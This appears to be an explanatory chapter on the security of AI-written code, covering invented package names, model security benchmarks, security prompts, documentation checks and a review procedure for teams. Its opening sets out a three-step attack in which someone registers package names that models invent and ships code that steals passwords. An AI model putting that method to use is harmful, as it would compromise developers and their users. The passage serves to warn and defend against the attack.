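The name `securehashlib` is plausible but invented, so the installation fails and the developer notices. However, public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript let almost anyone claim an unused name. An attacker can exploit this in three steps:

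1. Ask a popular model many ordinary programming questions and collect the package names it invents.
2. Register one of those names and upload a package that does what the name suggests, but also sends the passwords to the attacker.
3. Wait for the model to give the same name to a developer, who installs the package.

The program crashes on import until an attacker registers the package name, after which it runs and may pass every functional test. Some people have registered such names first to protect others. On RubyGems, Ruby's package registry, a harmless package called `arangodb` carries a warning that anyone who finds it may not have checked the code ChatGPT wrote for them.

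*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models invent packages, using 576,000 programs that 16 models wrote in two programming languages. On average, commercial models invented at least 5.2% of the packages and open-source models 21.7%. There were 205,474 different invented names.

These percentages are shares of packages, and a program usually imports several. If a program imports four and each has an independent 5.2% chance of being invented, the chance that at least one is invented is 1 − 0.948⁴, or about 19%. The real figure is probably lower, because a model that invents one package for an unusual task may well invent others for it.

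The attack only works if names recur. A name that a model invents once is of little use to an attacker, whereas one that it gives to many users is a good target. Wording matters here too. Krishna and colleagues warn that a rate measured with a single prompt is fragile, so they varied the wording and the task and sent every request five times. They counted the share of answers with at least one invented package:

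| | JavaScript | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.8% | 3.5% | 11.0% |
| Average of 11 models | 14.7% | 23.1% | 24.7% |

The lower rate for JavaScript is only partly reassuring. When the team counted, npm had about 3.4 million packages and Rust's registry about 170,000, so a name a model guesses is more likely to match an existing package in JavaScript. The program may then install a package that does something else.

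Krishna and colleagues also tried requests that named a nonexistent package. These requests led to invented packages nearly twice as often as ordinary ones did, though the team tried far fewer of them. Naming a library is therefore safe only if the name is right, because a user who misremembers it may get code that uses the wrong name.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but the problem persisted in GPT-5. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) counted 28 invented imports in 300 programs by GPT-5. This count can't be compared with the earlier rates because it includes invented parts of real packages, which an attacker can't register, and because the tasks used fast-changing frameworks.

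### Working code and secure code

Most generated programs now work, but far fewer are secure. In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report published a test of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 tasks. Some tasks came from CyberSecEval, which uses short pieces of code, and others from SusVibes, which asks for changes to real projects where a vulnerability once occurred. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the vulnerability being tested.

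The security company Checkmarx funded the test. Its summary, *The Weather Report*, states that the research organisation kept full control of the design and conclusions. The summary also gives the 24% to 36% as a share of the working code, not of all answers. If that is correct, somewhere between 20% and 34% of all answers were both working and secure.

Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, regularly tests language models with prompts that don't mention security. In July, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter but Not Safer* (Veracode, 2026) reported that nearly all the code was valid but only 56% of the answers passed the security test. In October, Veracode (2026) announced an average pass rate of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

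The improvement is less certain than it looks. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compared the October results with those from July:

| Kind of flaw | Passed in July | Passed in October |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

If each flaw is weighted equally, the October figures average 50.4%, not 62%, and the rise since July is about 1 point, not 6. The discrepancy could exist because some flaws had more tasks than others, but Vonk found no published weights. Veracode also tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so the new models may have raised the average even if none of the old ones improved.

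The claim of a record score is also doubtful. The October announcement gives the previous best score as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. That test had 80 tasks, so a difference of one percentage point is less than one task.

The two flaws with low scores differ in how hard they are to avoid. In cross-site scripting, an attacker enters text that a web page then runs as code, and many frameworks have a standard function that prevents this. Log injection is harder to recognise:

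```python
log.write("Failed login: " + name + "\n")
```

A visitor who enters a name with a line break in it can add a false entry to the log. To prevent this, the model has to infer that `name` came from a visitor, perhaps several functions earlier, and that no code has removed the line break since.

### Does it help to ask for secure code?

Adding security requirements to a request for a new application seems to help. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026), Claude Code with Opus 4.8 built six small web applications twice. The two requests for each application were identical except that one ended with a list of security requirements. Scanners and manual tests found 51 confirmed problems in the applications built without the list and 24 in those built with it. All 13 of the most serious problems were in the versions without the list. One application kept the secret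 key for its login tokens in its source code, so an attacker could forge a token for any user. Only manual testing confirmed that this attack was possible.

Each version was generated only once, so Andročec treats the result as a description of these twelve programs. But the count fell in all six pairs. If the list had no effect, the chance of all six changing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. That is some evidence of an effect, though one person judged all the findings and their severity.

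The experiment with 100 application descriptions is much larger. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each built every application with and without the security paragraph, making 400 in total:

| | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Problems per application | 20.1 | 13.5 |
| Direct dependencies per application | about 3.1 | about 6.4 |
| Serious problems in the applications' own code | 103 | 54 |
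| Serious warnings about dependencies | 198 | 344 |

The total number of scanner reports fell by about a third with both agents. Nobody confirmed the reports by hand, and most of the improvement was in settings such as cookies and the security headers that a website sends to browsers. Andročec acknowledges that the study didn't test a neutral paragraph of the same length for comparison.

The additional warnings came from additional packages. The paragraph asked for secure login sessions and password storage, and the agents often built these even when the application had no users. In 38 pairs of such applications for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on a server, 36 of those built with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 17 of those built without it. The number of serious warnings per dependency didn't rise.

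Much of the extra exposure came from `bcrypt`, `sqlite3` and `connect-sqlite3`, three npm packages that bring in build tools with known flaws. Of 79 Node.js applications that used these packages or alternatives to them, 12 used only alternatives that don't bring in the build tools, such as `bcryptjs`. Those 12 had no serious dependency warnings, while the other 67 averaged 5.1. Andročec suggests naming the safer packages in the prompt. This is a good hypothesis, but the comparison was made after the data were collected, and Claude Code had written 11 of the 12 applications.

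The paragraph's wording may have contributed. It included the phrase "a strong, salted algorithm (bcrypt or Argon2)", which refers to methods for storing passwords. But `bcrypt` is also the name of one of the three packages, so naming the method may have had the same effect as naming the library. An experiment could check this by changing only that word.

Security instructions have helped much less in other tests. In Kabanov's tests, an instruction to follow best practice improved the results on real projects by only 1 to 8 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues, who built SusVibes, found that hints about the likely kind of flaw raised security by about 3 points and lowered the share of working solutions by up to 7 points. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested five older models and found that security instructions reduced the average share of vulnerable programs from 64.8% to 60.8%.

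These results can all be true because the tests measure different things. An agent that builds a new application chooses the cookie settings and headers itself, and a general security paragraph in the prompt can change those choices. In an existing project, somebody has already made those choices, and SusVibes checks for one particular flaw in the logic. A security paragraph is therefore worth adding when a team starts an application, but it is a poor substitute for review when an agent changes an existing one. It also increased the median time to build an application from 180 to 350 seconds with Claude Code and from 129 to 168 with Codex.

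More structured instructions worked better in Kabanov's test. When the models first had to write a threat model (a list of possible attacks and the defence against each), 43% to 49% of answers were both working and secure. A separate security review after the code was written raised this to 47% to 56%. These extra steps cost four to five times as much as writing the code alone, and about half of the answers still failed. In several cases, a model named the right defence in its plan but left it out of the code, so it's worth reviewing the finished program as well as the plan. Telling the models to reason harder didn't improve security and halved the number of working solutions.

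### Checking the code against current documentation

Outdated library calls need a different remedy, because the model may have learned them from code that was correct at the time. Majdoub and colleagues built a system that gives the model current documentation and then checks the result:

1. A model lists the libraries that the task needs.
2. Software finds their official documentation and extracts import statements and short examples.
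3. The model writes the program from these.
4. Software compiles the program and installs any missing packages.
5. A model compares the program with the documentation and sends back corrections, and the cycle repeats if necessary.

They tested it on 300 tasks that use fast-changing Python frameworks for building AI applications, such as LangChain:

| Model | Correct, direct request | Correct, with the system | Library errors, direct request | Library errors, with the system |
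|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | 85% | 168 | 104 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71% | 83% | 196 | 114 |
| Qwen3 | 67% | 82% | 212 | 122 |
| Mistral | 64% | 78% | 302 | 137 |
| Llama 3 | 61% | 77% | 339 | 176 |

The gain of "up to 16%" in the paper's abstract is Llama 3's 16 points, and GPT-5 gained only 4. A program counted as correct if it compiled and used its libraries properly. The team didn't run functional tests, so a program with the wrong formula could pass. The system also had several chances to get the code right, while a direct request allowed only one. The system's final check tests for the same kind of error that the score counts.

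The documentation itself still seems to matter. With only the documentation removed from the system, DeepSeek-V3 scored 75%, losing most of its 12-point gain. The system also fetches documentation for every library on the list, so it doesn't rely on the model to look up functions that seem familiar.

The system automatically installs a missing package once it has confirmed that PyPI has one of that name, which would be risky in everyday use. The check blocks invented names that nobody has registered, but not those that an attacker has registered. A person should approve the package before the system installs it.

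### Instruction files in the repository

A team that has settled on its libraries can record them in an instruction file such as AGENTS.md. Gloaguen found that agents follow these files well but don't generally complete more tasks because of them, which suggests that the files are better for enforcing a choice than for making code work. The files also made each task more expensive, so a short file is better than a long one.

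Andročec recommends putting security requirements in these files too. This is reasonable, but both experiments put the requirements in the request itself. A general security paragraph in the file would also apply to tasks that don't need it, and could lead the model to add login packages to a program without user accounts.

A broad rule about style carries a risk as well. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, telling agents to follow the project's existing style increased the effect of insecure code nearby. More specific rules might avoid both problems:

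```markdown
- Use pandas for tables, at the version in requirements.txt.
- Calculate standard deviations with ddof=0.
- Match the existing names and layout, but check all file paths
  and database queries, even where the existing code does not.
- Ask before adding a package, and explain why it is needed.
```

These lines are an untested example. A team can test its own file by giving the agent the same ten or twenty tasks several times with and without it, then comparing the imports, new dependencies and test results.

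### A procedure for a team

The evidence supports some parts of a working procedure better than others:

1. State the library and the required behaviour. This rests on experiments. Naming the user's service cut unrequested replacements by two thirds, and deleting a requirement did more damage than vague wording. State the version as well, but include current documentation for any function that has changed, because a version number alone didn't improve accuracy in Cipollone's tests.
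2. Write the tests from the requirements before looking at any generated code. This is mostly judgement, though von Arx and colleagues showed that tests developed on one framework's programs can change the scores of others.
3. For important code, ask with several wordings and run the same tests on every program. Experiments show that different wordings can succeed on different tasks, but it is a judgement that this is worth the cost. Three programs are a modest check. If a wording produces a faulty program one time in five, three attempts will include a faulty one only about half the time (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49).
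4. Review every new dependency before installing it. Experiments show that agents add unnecessary packages and that models invent names, but the details of the review are a matter of judgement. Check who publishes the package, whether the project needs it and when it first appeared. If somebody registered it after the model's training data end, the model can't have learned the name from ordinary use. The agent may have found a genuine new package online, or an attacker may have claimed an invented name.
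5. Add a separate security review for code that handles input from outside. Kabanov's test supports this step, but also shows that a model's review misses a great deal, so a person should check the most sensitive parts.

For the standard deviation, the request might be: "Write `spread(values)` with pandas. Return the population standard deviation of a list of numbers, and 0 for a single number. Don't add other packages." These tests check the result without depending on the library:

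```python
assert spread([2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7, 9]) == 2.0
assert spread([5]) == 0
```

A program with the pandas default fails both. If the programs pass but behave differently on an input that the tests don't cover, the request may not have specified what should happen for that input. For an empty list, for example, pandas returns NaN, while the equivalent function in Python's `statistics` module raises an error. The team has to decide which behavior it wants and add it to the request and the tests.
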